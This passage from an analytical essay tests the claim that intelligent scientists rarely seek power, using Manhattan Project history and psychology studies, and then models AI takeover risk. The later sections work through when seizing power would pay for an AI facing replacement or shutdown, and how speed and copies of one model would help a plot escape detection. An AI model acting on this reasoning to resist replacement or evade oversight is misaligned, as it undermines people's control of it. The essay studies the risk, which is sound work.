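In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to quit the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get a bomb. Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year Rotblat had learned that the Germans had given up their project, and he asked to go home to Britain.

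Rotblat found it hard even to leave Los Alamos. The intelligence chief there produced a dossier alleging that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with bomb secrets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but the officer still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve, switched to medical physics, and spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

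Rotblat asked other scientists why they had stayed on the bomb project after the German threat ended. The most common answer was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat counts all these scientists among the minority with a social conscience. He says most scientists had no moral scruples and were happy to let others decide how to use their work.

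If Rotblat is right, the typical Manhattan Project scientist is a poor model for safe AI. The attitude that kept these scientists from wanting to control the bomb also made it easy for them to hand it over. An AI system with the same attitude would not try to rule anyone, but it would build whatever its operators asked for. Rotblat was writing some forty years later about people he disagreed with, though, and Daniels's poll suggests that many Chicago scientists did care. About two thirds of the academic staff he polled voted, and most of those who voted preferred some kind of warning. Still, only Rotblat gave up his job, which was harder than voting in a secret ballot.

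### Oppenheimer and von Neumann

After the war some physicists gained influence over governments, Oppenheimer most of all. He was a principal drafter of the 1946 plan in Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, under which an international agency would take over the atomic work that endangered international security. The plan would have concentrated enormous power, though not in his own hands, and the Soviet Union rejected the version that America put forward.

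Oppenheimer also chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over America's nuclear programme from the Army in 1947. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a rushed programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled it three months later. Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security-clearance review* (2026) traces Oppenheimer's conflict with officials and military officers to his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his wish for international control.

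In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether J. Robert Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints much of the transcript. Wendell Latimer, a Berkeley chemist who testified against him, said he had kept wondering what gave Oppenheimer "such tremendous power over these men", meaning other scientists. Latimer's complaint comes close to a charge of power-seeking, but he was describing Oppenheimer's ability to persuade. The hearing board voted two to one against Oppenheimer and the commissioners four to one, which ended his career as a government adviser.

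John von Neumann testified for Oppenheimer, although he had wanted a much faster hydrogen-bomb programme. He called his own view of the morality of the weapon "hard boiled" but said he had no doubt about Oppenheimer's loyalty. He said the wartime scientists had been like little children, suddenly dealing with something that could blow up the world, and had to make up a code of conduct as they went along. He thought some people needed two months to do this and others two years.

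In their debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky say only that von Neumann had opinions about politics, but he went well beyond that. According to *Passing of a Great Mind*, Blair's 1957 obituary in Life magazine, he urged the United States after the war to build stronger atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had any. He thought world government was inevitable, but impossible while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. By 1950, according to Blair, he was saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

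Together, these views come close to a plan for takeover by a country rather than a person. Blair doesn't say who heard the remark, and people exaggerate at parties. But the position seems to have been well known, and Blair calls von Neumann one of the few scientists who advocated preventive war and says he reached that position coldly, by reasoning. That resembles the danger Yudkowsky describes, in which an agent with no strong desire to dominate people concludes that control would solve its problem.

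Von Neumann also had access to power. Blair describes him as the Air Force's principal adviser on nuclear weapons and the strongest scientific influence on the decision to speed up long-range missiles. In October 1954 President Eisenhower chose him for the Atomic Energy Commission, for what Time reported was a five-year term. The Air Force and the senators who confirmed him insisted that he also keep chairing the Air Force's missile panel. The American Institute of Physics record *John Von Neumann* lists him as a commissioner from 1955 to 1957, when he died of cancer. Near the end of his life, the Secretary of Defense and much of the Air Force's leadership gathered in his hospital suite to consult him.

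He used this access to give advice. As a commissioner he had one vote in five, and no president adopted preventive war. A defender of the argument can fairly say that he worked within the rules and stood up for an opponent at some risk to his own popularity. But much of the restraint that prevented the attack he wanted was external, because other people had to agree to it.

### Einstein, Weizmann and less famous cases

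In November 1952, after the death of Israel's first president, Chaim Weizmann, the Israeli government offered Einstein the post. He declined, saying that he had spent his life on objective matters and lacked the aptitude and experience to deal with people and hold office. This is better evidence for LeCun than Einstein's mere lack of power, because Einstein turned something down. But the presidency was largely ceremonial and would not have given him control of an army.

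Chaim Weizmann, a biochemist, accepted the presidency of Israel, which Einstein later refused. Weizmann had developed a fermentation process for making acetone, which Britain badly needed in the First World War, and had led the World Zionist Organization for most of the years from 1920 to 1946. He is said to have resented how little power came with the presidency.

Other scientists paused or gave up research because of where it might lead. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules, which the American government largely adopted the following year. The pause was short and left scientists in charge of the rules, so they gave up fairly little. Many of the scientists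 pursuing parts of the research towards mirror life, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones, gave up more. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes how they recently published a warning in *Science* and publicly abandoned the work.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s, took home designs for enriching uranium and became a national hero for his part in Pakistan's bomb. He then built a network that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He never tried to rule Pakistan, but he probably did more to spread nuclear weapons than anyone who has tried to. In 2004 he confessed on television, and Pakistan's president pardoned him but kept him under house arrest for years. People still argue about how far money, fame or politics drove him and how much his government knew.

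The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also had scientists among its members. Nielsen says it grew from its beginnings in 1987 to more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated people in their twenties and thirties, some with expertise in science and technology. After a failed bid for political power in 1990, its leaders turned from predicting an apocalypse to trying to cause one. They ran programmes to develop chemical and biological weapons, and their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. Most members knew nothing about the programmes or the attacks. The cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, was a yoga teacher, so here too the researchers served someone else's ambition, but some of them knew what they were working towards.

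### Danger from the product

Well over 100,000 people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hardly any of the scientists who made the bombs possible wanted power. Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, thinks people keep missing this kind of danger when they argue about AI. He sees the fundamental problem as the power that superhuman AI systems confer, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines". Most people who discuss the risk of catastrophe from these systems ask whether they will escape human control.

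Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons, and Nielsen thinks nobody could have had those benefits without the weapons. He concludes that a system that understands nature much better than people do will find dangerous truths alongside the useful ones. He worries that these may include a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology capable of ending humanity. Few people may want to end the world, but Nielsen argues that many want power over others, and that competition between them could greatly advance dangerous technologies.

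Von Neumann had reached a similar view by 1955, when he was serving on the Atomic Energy Commission. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) attributed the crisis he foresaw to the growth of technology in a world that had become too small and too poorly organised for it, rather than to accidents or human error.

This limits the significance of the possibility claim but does not refute it. Someone can believe that a research AI would be as unambitious as Fermi and still expect a disaster if its owner is ambitious. LeCun's remarks about Einstein concern only whether the researcher will seize power, not whether the research is safe.

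Nielsen goes too far, however, when he calls control of the systems a side issue. A physicist with scruples could not do much in 1945, because Groves could replace anyone who left. AI developers could in principle train the same scruples into every copy of a model, so that a user refused by one copy could not turn to a more willing one. Nielsen replies that such scruples are easy to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly released model far more willing to help with dangerous biology. That is a serious problem for models that anyone can download, but a less serious one for models that stay on a company's own computers, where the danger comes from the company and whoever can give it orders.

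### Scientist, institution or species

The cases so far mostly compare an AI system with one scientist. That comparison suits a system that works on a single problem while a chemist reads its results, but it works less well for a large developer, which might run a whole research organisation of AI systems.

Many members of the Manhattan Project were mild people with varied opinions about the war, but together they built a terrible weapon for a government that used it twice within a month of the first test. For the next four years, the United States was the only country with the bomb, and it did not use it to conquer anyone else. This is mildly reassuring about what institutions do with an overwhelming advantage, but it is a single case, and von Neumann favoured preventive war. The project also shows that a group's actions can't be predicted from its members' temperaments. Thousands of AI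 agents that each stick to a modest task could likewise produce something that none of them aimed at.

For humans as a species, the premise that intelligence doesn't lead to dominance is false. Humans used their intelligence to take over the planet from other animals. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that wild mammals make up only about 4% of the mass of mammals on Earth, and nearly all the rest is people and their livestock. As with the orangutans' forests, nobody had to want to dominate for this to happen. Groups of people have treated each other with the same indifference, and Nielsen mentions colonial powers that destroyed indigenous populations, often without malice.

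The species comparison is relevant to AI because of the possible gap in ability that Perrigo raised with LeCun, and because of how many AIs there could be. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that anyone who can create one artificial von Neumann can create an army of them. In the 2025 essay he imagines a million, each running a thousand times faster than a person, which together would do a billion years of research work in a single year. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in the world in 2018, who would need more than a century to do the same amount of work.

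The comparison with humans' rise over other animals is limited because other animals did not design humans, could not read their plans and could not switch them off. People decide how many copies of an AI system to run and what it can access. Humans also took tens of thousands of years to become dominant, with nobody monitoring them. So the comparison does not show that people will let a large gap in ability open between themselves and AI without safeguards.

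### What zero takeovers prove

These cases were chosen because they are famous or striking. Single cases can refute a claim that something never happens. Rotblat's shows that a scientist can quit work on a weapon, and von Neumann's shows that a brilliant, sociable mathematician can argue for a first strike. But a list of cases can't show how often scientists behave either way, and a list that began with Khan would leave a different impression from one that began with Einstein. Estimating the rate requires counting all researchers, including the millions nobody has heard of.

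Suppose that each of $N$ researchers independently has the same probability $p$ of carrying out a takeover. The probability that none of them does so is $(1-p)^N$. Statisticians usually ask how large $p$ could be before this fell below 5%, and the answer is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The approximation, called the rule of three, works because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. With the 8.9 million researchers UNESCO counted and no takeovers, $p_{\max}$ is about one in three million.

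Even a very low risk per scientist could mean a large total risk across a million copies of an AI model. If each copy independently had a one-in-three-million chance of taking over, the chance that at least one would do so is about 28%. The record also looks worse if we count attempts as well as successes. Some of Aum's scientists knowingly helped with a plan for an apocalypse, so the number of attempts isn't zero and the rule of three doesn't apply to them.

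The larger problem is that $N$ may be zero. Only researchers with a real chance of takeover can provide evidence about what researchers do with one. A graduate student who studies beetles never had the opportunity, so she showed no restraint by not taking over the world. Von Neumann had one vote in five on the Atomic Energy Commission, and Oppenheimer lost his influence in a few weeks. Angela Merkel, a research chemist before she entered politics, ran Germany for sixteen years and then left, but voters and parliament could have removed her.

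| Who counts as a trial | $N$ | Highest rate that zero takeovers allows |
|---|---|---|
| Every researcher in 2018 | 8.9 million | about 1 in 3 million |
| Thirty researchers with a real chance | 30 | about 10% |
| Five researchers with a real chance | 5 | 45% |
| One researcher with a real chance | 1 | 95% |
| Nobody | 0 | no limit |

The middle three rows use invented numbers, and the rows for five and one use the exact formula because $3/N$ is too crude for such small groups. If the last row is the right one, the peaceful record of scientists is compatible with any rate, including 100%. Scientists would still have been harmless, but perhaps because none of them could have done harm.

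The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Human researchers are only roughly so, since they share laws and schooling. Copies of one AI model are much further from it. When trials resemble each other, survey statisticians replace $N$ with a smaller effective number,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly the trials go together, from 0 for independent trials to 1 for identical ones. If $\rho$ is only 0.01, a million copies are worth about a hundred independent trials, and the bound on the rate rises from three in a million to about 3%. If the copies all share one disposition, so that either every copy would seize power when it could or none would, $\rho$ is 1 and the million copies count as one trial. The bound is then 95%.

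If a million harmless runs of one model are a fair sample of the work people will give it, they show that it seldom misbehaves at that work. They are much weaker evidence about the next model, which will come from a different training run, or about how this model would act in a situation where a takeover would succeed, if none of the runs included such a situation.

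## What studies of ability, ambition and leadership find

LeCun's remark that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate is a claim about people in general. Almost no researcher has had a real chance to take over the world, but the claim can be tested with data on the millions of people who have had the chance to stand for a council, run a company or answer a psychologist's questions about how much they like being in charge.

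The remark conflates wanting power, seeking it and getting it. Wanting power is a motive, which psychologists mostly measure with questionnaires. Seeking power is behaviour, such as standing for election or joining an armed group. Getting power is an outcome that depends on luck, rivals and what other people will tolerate. Someone can want power without ever seeking it, and a reluctant candidate can get power she hardly wanted. LeCun's Einstein example uses evidence about getting power to reach a conclusion about wanting it.

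### How much clever people want to lead

*Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) is the largest test of whether people with more ability also want more influence. It pooled 159 samples, totaling 418,630 people, with scores for both general mental ability and dominance, which is roughly a tendency to take charge and influence others. The average correlation was 0.09, or 0.11 after correcting for the unreliability of the tests.

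A correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one trait doesn't help predict the other. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone who is $z$ standard deviations above average in ability will on average be $r \times z$ standard deviations above average in dominance. An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above average. With $r = 0.11$, people at that level would on average be about a third of a standard deviation above average in dominance, so the typical one would be more dominant than about 63% of the population. LeCun is therefore wrong if "nothing" means exactly nothing, but the link is weak.

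The link with ambition is weaker still. Stanek and Ones found an average correlation of 0.05 across 78 samples and 46,473 people. They estimate that in most groups the true figure lies between −0.16 and 0.29, so in some groups cleverer people tend to be less ambitious. For fluid ability, which is skill at solving unfamiliar problems, the correlation was 0.05 with dominance and −0.03 with ambition.

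These numbers have two weaknesses. The personality scores are mostly self-reported, and a single huge survey of American high-school students, Project Talent, drives some of the results, as Stanek and Ones acknowledge in *Of Anchors & Sails*. That survey probably also supplies most of the people behind the dominance figure. The results for compassion show how much the sample and the test can matter. Compassion correlated at 0.21 with general ability but at −0.05 with fluid ability, so someone could cite a large sample to argue either that clever people are kinder or that they are less kind.

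Still, nobody has a better estimate. *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (2023), a journal article by Stanek and Ones, covers 60,690 correlations from millions of people. The traits strongly linked to cognitive ability are ones like enjoying ideas and working hard. Stanek and Ones follow a common guideline that treats a correlation of 0.10 as small but possibly important over the long run.

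### Great scientists and their colleagues

LeCun's claim is about intelligent people, but the argument from human scientists needs a claim about a different group, people who can do transformative research. In the 1920s, the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 children with IQs above 140. Most did well in school and in the professions, but according to Grosul's *In Search of the Creative Scientific Personality* (2010), they turned out relatively uncreative. Terman's team also tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez as boys and rejected both because their scores were too low, though both later won Nobel Prizes. Grosul reports that scientists have an average IQ of about 120 and that intelligence hardly predicts creativity above that level, though psychologists dispute such a sharp cut-off.

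Great scientists seem to differ from their colleagues partly in personality. The main evidence is a 1998 meta-analysis by the psychologist Gregory Feist, which pooled 83 studies of scientists and artists. Feist expressed each difference between two groups as $d$, the gap between their averages measured in standard deviations.

Scientists as a group look much as LeCun would expect. Feist's later summary, excerpted at length in Gwern Branwen's *The Personality of (great/creative) Scientists*, reports that across 26 studies, scientists were about half a standard deviation more conscientious and more in control of their impulses than people in other occupations, and somewhat more introverted.

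The results differ when Feist compares creative scientists with less creative ones. Matuschak lists them in *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits*. Creative scientists scored higher on dominance ($d = 0.53$), self-acceptance ($d = 0.69$) and extraversion ($d = 0.39$). A difference of 0.53 means that the typical creative scientist was more dominant than about 70% of the less creative ones. According to Grosul, Feist describes creative scientists as arrogant, self-confident, ambitious and autonomous. Grosul adds that the more creative ones were less agreeable and less conscientious than their peers.

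This is awkward for the argument, because the scientists who matter most to it score highest on dominance and ambition. But Feist's findings are milder than they may sound. The dominance scale is part of a general personality questionnaire, and a confident person who speaks up in meetings and likes to run things will score high on it. The largest difference was in tolerance, at $d = 0.77$.

The direction of causation is also unclear, since years of praise and a large laboratory might well make a person more dominant. Feist and Frank Barron avoided this problem in another study by assessing students at about 27 and following them for 44 years. Students who were more tolerant, or more interested in how other people think, had produced more creative work by the age of 72. Those two traits considerably improved predictions of creative work even after the researchers allowed for intellect and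 potential. The extracts that Branwen collected include no similar result for dominance.

A study of 196 academic psychologists, also among Branwen's extracts, measured how much they liked hard problems, hard work and beating other people. Those who liked hard problems and hard work published more papers and received more citations. Those who liked beating other people also published more, but received fewer citations. If citations are a fair measure of influence, competitiveness helps scientists produce more papers but doesn't help them produce important ones.

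Newer work mostly reviews the old evidence. In *Finding and Developing the 21st Century Scientific Pioneer*, Roberts, Feist and colleagues (2024) conclude, as Feist did in 1998, that high dominance, ambition and openness and low agreeableness distinguish creative scientists. They also note that this research covers mainly twentieth-century scientists and call for tests on people other than older white men. Grosul, whose thesis Feist supervised, did collect new data, from 145 American scientists, and measured creativity by publications and citations. The more creative scientists were more open to experience, more neurotic and lower in psychoticism, a trait that combines hostility, aggression and impulsiveness. She didn't measure dominance separately, so her study doesn't test Feist's finding on that point, but it does suggest that the best scientists tend not to be hostile.

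### Precocious children and what interests them

Adult scientists have already succeeded, so it helps to start with children. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed several groups of Americans since the 1970s, most of whom took a university entrance test at about 13 and scored far above the norm for their age. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* looks at those who, at 13, were stronger in mathematics than in verbal tests and had strong theoretical and economic interests. By the age of 35, they were more likely to have professorships, grants and patents in science and engineering, and to be executives at Fortune 500 science and technology companies.

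The interest scores came from the Study of Values, a questionnaire with six scales. The political scale, which measures interest in power, is not among the markers of the future scientists, but the economic scale is. Some of these children did go on to leadership positions.

Research on vocational interests supports the same conclusion. The psychologist John Holland sorted interests into six types and arranged them in a hexagon, with similar types next to each other. The investigative type, an interest in analysing and finding things out, is directly opposite the enterprising type, an interest in persuading, selling and leading. If Holland is right, these two interests are among the least likely to go together, and people who choose research will tend not to want to be managers. That fits LeCun's description of himself as having no desire to be anyone's boss.

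Interests are preferences among jobs, though, and someone who finds management dull may still want a great deal of money, credit or influence over how people use her discoveries. *Systematic Literature Review*, which covers gifted adults at work, reports that the men in the precocious group cared slightly more than the women about career success, high earnings and knowing that their achievements have an impact. Because both groups were gifted, these differences don't show how either compares with everyone else.

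*Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* found only eight studies of leadership in gifted teenagers. In one, 234 students at an American summer programme scored on average 0.67 standard deviations above the norm on leadership, though those with the highest test scores did slightly worse than the rest. Teenagers who sign up for a summer programme may be unusually confident, which could account for the high average.

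### Clever people and bad intentions

Liking to lead is fairly harmless, so the *dark triad* might be a better comparison with the fears about AI. Its three traits are narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness and a lack of remorse). In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (2013), Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues tested two opposing hypotheses across 48 samples. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that very clever people exploit others more, and the "compensatory" hypothesis is that less clever people do, to make up for their disadvantage. The evidence supported neither.

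A newer meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (2022), covered 143 studies. According to Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs its own studies of personality, its correlations between intelligence and the dark triad traits ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, compared with −0.05 to 0.03 in the older one. In Clearer Thinking's own sample of 701 people, those with higher IQs tended to be less narcissistic ($r = -0.20$) and less sadistic ($r = -0.24$), while Machiavellianism was unrelated to IQ. In *Ordinary extraordinary* (2020), Likhanov, Tsigeman and colleagues used questionnaires that included the dark triad to compare 973 adolescents selected for excellence in science and mathematics with 1,261 others aged about 15. They call the differences in personality "elusive".

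LeCun has strong support here, with two qualifications. Stanek and Ones found essentially no link between Machiavellianism and general ability, but they found a correlation of 0.10 with inductive reasoning in four samples containing 72,153 people. Inductive reasoning, or finding the rule behind a pattern, is close to what scientists do. Questionnaires are also a poor way to identify manipulative people. If clever Machiavellians are better at guessing which answers look good, the results could miss a real link between Machiavellianism and ability.

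In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog traced the education of about 500 members of violent Islamist groups. They could establish the university subject of roughly 200, and about 45% of those had studied engineering, several times the expected share. They also found engineers on the violent far right, but few on the violent far left. They explain the pattern partly by blocked ambition, because engineers in several Muslim countries could not find the careers they had trained for. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good jobs, this excess was largely absent. Gambetta and Hertog also suggest that engineering attracts more people who want order and clear answers.

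Only a tiny fraction of the world's engineers have ever joined such a group, and engineers are not research scientists. The finding is still relevant because an average across all clever people can hide a technical profession whose members, under certain conditions, turn to violence far more often than usual, though still rarely. The Saudi exception is also relevant because similar people with similar training behaved differently when they had an acceptable way to get what they wanted.

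### Who ends up in charge

Intelligence is more clearly related to getting power than to wanting it. *Intelligence and leadership* (Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, which rose to 0.27 after a correction for the small number of low-ability people in many studies. The correlation was higher when researchers relied on how intelligent a leader seemed than when they used a written test. Looking intelligent apparently also helps people become leaders, and people may assume that leaders are intelligent.

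The relation may reverse at the highest scores. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton (2017) compared the intelligence scores of 379 mid-level managers in seven multinational companies with other people's ratings of their leadership (EHS Today). Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The Psychologist reports that managers with IQs above 128 clearly used good leadership methods less often, but did not use harmful methods more. The University of Lausanne, where Antonakis works, notes that the result rests mainly on subordinates' perceptions, and Scientific American adds that groups with smarter leaders do better on objective measures. The study may therefore show only that brilliant people are hard to follow. If so, some brilliant scientists have little power because other people prefer not to be led by them, whether or not they want it.

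Two Swedish studies avoid several of these problems, because the army tested nearly all young men at 18, long before any of them had power. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked these tests to records of municipal politics. Their data cover about 14 million people, of whom roughly 150,000 had stood for office and 53,000 had won. On average, the winners scored higher on intelligence and leadership than the population, and higher than members of their own families. Their parents' incomes and occupations closely matched those of the country as a whole. Dal Bó and colleagues were testing economic models in which less able people have more reason to enter politics, and they found the opposite pattern.

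These numbers also show that seeking power differs from getting it. Only about 1% of the people in the data ever stood for election, and about a third of those won. A seat on a Swedish council carries very modest power, and many people probably stand from a sense of duty.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, matched the army test results of more than a million men to later records of who ran Swedish companies. About 26,000 of the men did, according to Business Insider's *An uncomfortable view on what really makes a CEO successful*. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. Chief executives differed most from other highly skilled men in non-cognitive ability, which army psychologists judged by interview.

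The top 5% of a million men is 50,000 men, so being in it is good but not rare. In an earlier version of their paper, Adams and colleagues note that more than a hundred other managers had better traits than the typical large-company chief executive. In a still earlier version, they calculate that these executives were in the top 0.2% for pay, and that the traits explained less than a quarter of their pay premium. They conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. Both Swedish studies leave out motives, so they can't show whether the able men who never ran anything had wanted to.

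Selection for ability looks stronger among American leaders. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research* puts about half of the leaders it covers in the top 1% in ability, fifty times the share in the general population. The figure is 20.6% for members of the House of Representatives and 90.1% for academics who attend the World Economic Forum at Davos. But the researchers inferred ability from whether someone had attended a university with very high average test scores. Such universities also provide rich friends and a famous name, which help people get power whatever their intelligence, so the figures mix the effects of intelligence with those of other advantages.

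Intelligence correlates moderately with power among people, because groups prefer able leaders up to a point and choose them. This weakens any argument that intelligent people are harmless because they end up powerless.

### Rare is not the same as absent

A correlation of zero between intelligence and the desire for power means only that people who strongly want power over others are as common among top researchers as among everybody else. If 1% of people have this desire, a group of 10,000 top researchers will include about 100 of them. A laboratory of 100 people will have at least one with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

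The studies above suggest the share may be larger, if dominance scores roughly indicate how much people want power and follow a bell curve even at the extremes.

| Assumption about the 10,000 researchers | Number with a desire for power as strong as the top 1% of the population |
|---|---|
| Ability and the desire are unrelated | 100 |
| The correlation is 0.11, and the researchers come from the top 1% in ability | about 200 |
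| Their average desire is 0.53 standard deviations above the population's | about 360 |

The last row uses Feist's gap between creative and less creative scientists. This assumes that the less creative ones are typical of the population, which may be wrong. The calculation is only meant to show that a small shift in an average can double or triple the number of people at the extreme.

Wanting is only the first of three steps. If $N$ people each have a probability $w$ of strongly wanting control, a probability $t$ of trying to seize it if they want it, and a probability $g$ of getting it if they try, the expected number of takeovers is

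$$E = N \times w \times t \times g.$$

Let $N$ be 10,000 and $w$ be 1%. If one in ten of those who want control ever tries, and one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, $E$ is 0.001. We would see no takeovers by scientists, just as we do now, even though a hundred of these researchers would like to carry one out. If $g$ rises to one half and nothing else changes, $E$ becomes 5. It would probably be higher, since better odds would raise $t$ too. The questionnaires are evidence only about $w$, while the peaceful record of scientists is evidence about the whole product.

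### Correlations in a different kind of mind

A correlation describes how people differ and leaves out whatever they have in common. Intelligence does not predict whether a person has a heart, because everyone has one. Likewise, everyone might have a substantial appetite for status, and its correlation with intelligence could still be zero. If the selection claim is right and evolution gave people such an appetite, studies comparing people with one another can't show whether an AI system would lack it.

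The size of a correlation also depends on what made the individuals differ. Height hardly predicts reading ability among adults, but it predicts it quite well among primary school children, because the taller ones are mostly older and have had more lessons. Human adults differ in intelligence and dominance because of their genes, upbringing and experience, and the two traits end up nearly independent. AI models differ because developers train them with different amounts of computing power, different data and different rewards. If training on long, difficult tasks makes a model more capable and also rewards it for acquiring whatever the task needs, the more capable models will be more acquisitive, which the correlation of 0.09 in humans would not have predicted. Developers could also create the opposite relation by training their most capable models hardest to accept limits.

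Few of these people also scored more than three or four standard deviations above the average, and Antonakis and colleagues' study of managers shows that a relation can change direction well within that range. Nobody can assume that a linear trend among students and army recruits would continue for a system that does years of research in a day.

The human data establish that, in one kind of mind, a great increase in ability brings very little extra desire to be in charge. This is good evidence against the view that the desire comes with intelligence, and it supports the claim that research capability need not be dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would seek power as a means to other goals, because researchers can use a questionnaire to measure whether a person enjoys telling others what to do, but can't easily use one to learn what she would do if taking control were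 the surest way to finish her life's work.

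## Institutions, dependence on others and mortality as limits on human scientists

External limits may explain much of scientists' peaceful record, so it matters how much each one restrains them and whether it would also restrain an AI system.

### What a takeover would have to offer

A scientist weighing a bid for control has to count what failure would cost her as well as her odds of finishing her project. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds, $G$ the value of success to whoever attempts it, $L$ the cost of failure, and $S$ the value of carrying on within the rules. The attempt pays when

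$$pG - (1-p)L > S,$$

which means that the chance of success has to be higher than

$$p^* = \frac{S+L}{G+L}.$$

Suppose a scientist expects to live and work for another twenty years. Her career is worth 5 units a year to her and ruling the country would be worth 50, so the total value of her career, $S$, is 100 and the total value of ruling, $G$, is 1,000. If she tried to seize power and failed, the resulting prison and disgrace would be worth −100 to her. She would need about an 18% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile, which is far more than any real scientist has.

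Now change the terms one at a time, as they might change for an AI system.

| Case | $S$ | $G$ | $L$ | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scientist | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 18% |
| Nobody can imprison it | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |
| It does not age, and expects 200 years instead of 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 11% |
| It does not age, but expects its developer to replace it in two years if it obeys | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.1% |
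| The same, and nobody can imprison it | 10 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Freedom from ageing adds little by itself to an AI system's incentive to seize power, because it would lengthen a career of honest work as much as a period of rule. The incentive grows much more if an obedient system would soon be replaced but could last for centuries by taking power. Developers do replace models quickly: OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and announced in January 2026 that it would retire it from ChatGPT. The prospect of replacement matters only to a system that wants something its successor would not pursue, or that minds being replaced.

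Such a system would also be hard to deter with punishment. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that an AI that already expects its owners to switch it off has little more to fear from a legal penalty.

Speed, copies and independence from human helpers affect $p$ instead. Suppose a plot takes two years to prepare and investigators have a 10% chance of uncovering it each month. The chance that it stays secret is $0.9^{24}$, or about 8%. A plotter ten times as fast needs only 2.4 months, which raises the chance to 78%. Speed helps less with steps that take physical time, such as moving soldiers. Suppose also that the plot needs 500 helpers, each with a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If copies of one AI model do most of the work and only 20 people are needed,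 the chance is 82%, provided that no copy reports the plot either.

With both changes, the chance of getting through preparation undetected rises from about one in 2,000 to nearly two in three. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the risk of being noticed and the need for other people's help restrain a human plotter far more than the fear of prison does.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, treats the threat of shutdown more carefully. His AI earns a reward $r$ at every step, values each later step by a factor $\gamma$ less than the one before, and faces a probability $d$ of shutdown at each step for as long as people control it. Takeover costs it $C$ once and ends the threat. The two courses are worth

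$$V_{\text{comply}} = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-d)}, \qquad V_{\text{takeover}} = \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - C.$$

With $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 0.01$, complying is worth about 50 to the AI and takeover is worth 99 minus its cost, so the AI does better by taking over if the cost is below about 49. A less patient AI, with $\gamma = 0.9$, gets 9.2 from complying and at most 9 from takeover, so it would comply even if takeover had no cost. How far ahead an AI looks therefore matters as much as how capable it is.

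Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds, which leaves out the risk of failure, the thing that most restrains people. If a failed attempt ended the AI, his patient agent would need a better than 51% chance of winning, even if trying had no other downside. He also argues that if the AI would lose nothing by trying, people who understand this have reason to shut it down first, so he finds no stable peace between them.

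### What audits and reviewers catch

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken tested how much audits reduce theft in over 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. He raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% in some villages, and had independent engineers estimate what each road should have cost. Without a guaranteed audit, more than a quarter of the money went missing. Guaranteed audits cut that share by eight percentage points, so most of the theft continued even when officials knew that auditors were coming. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the jobs to their own relatives.

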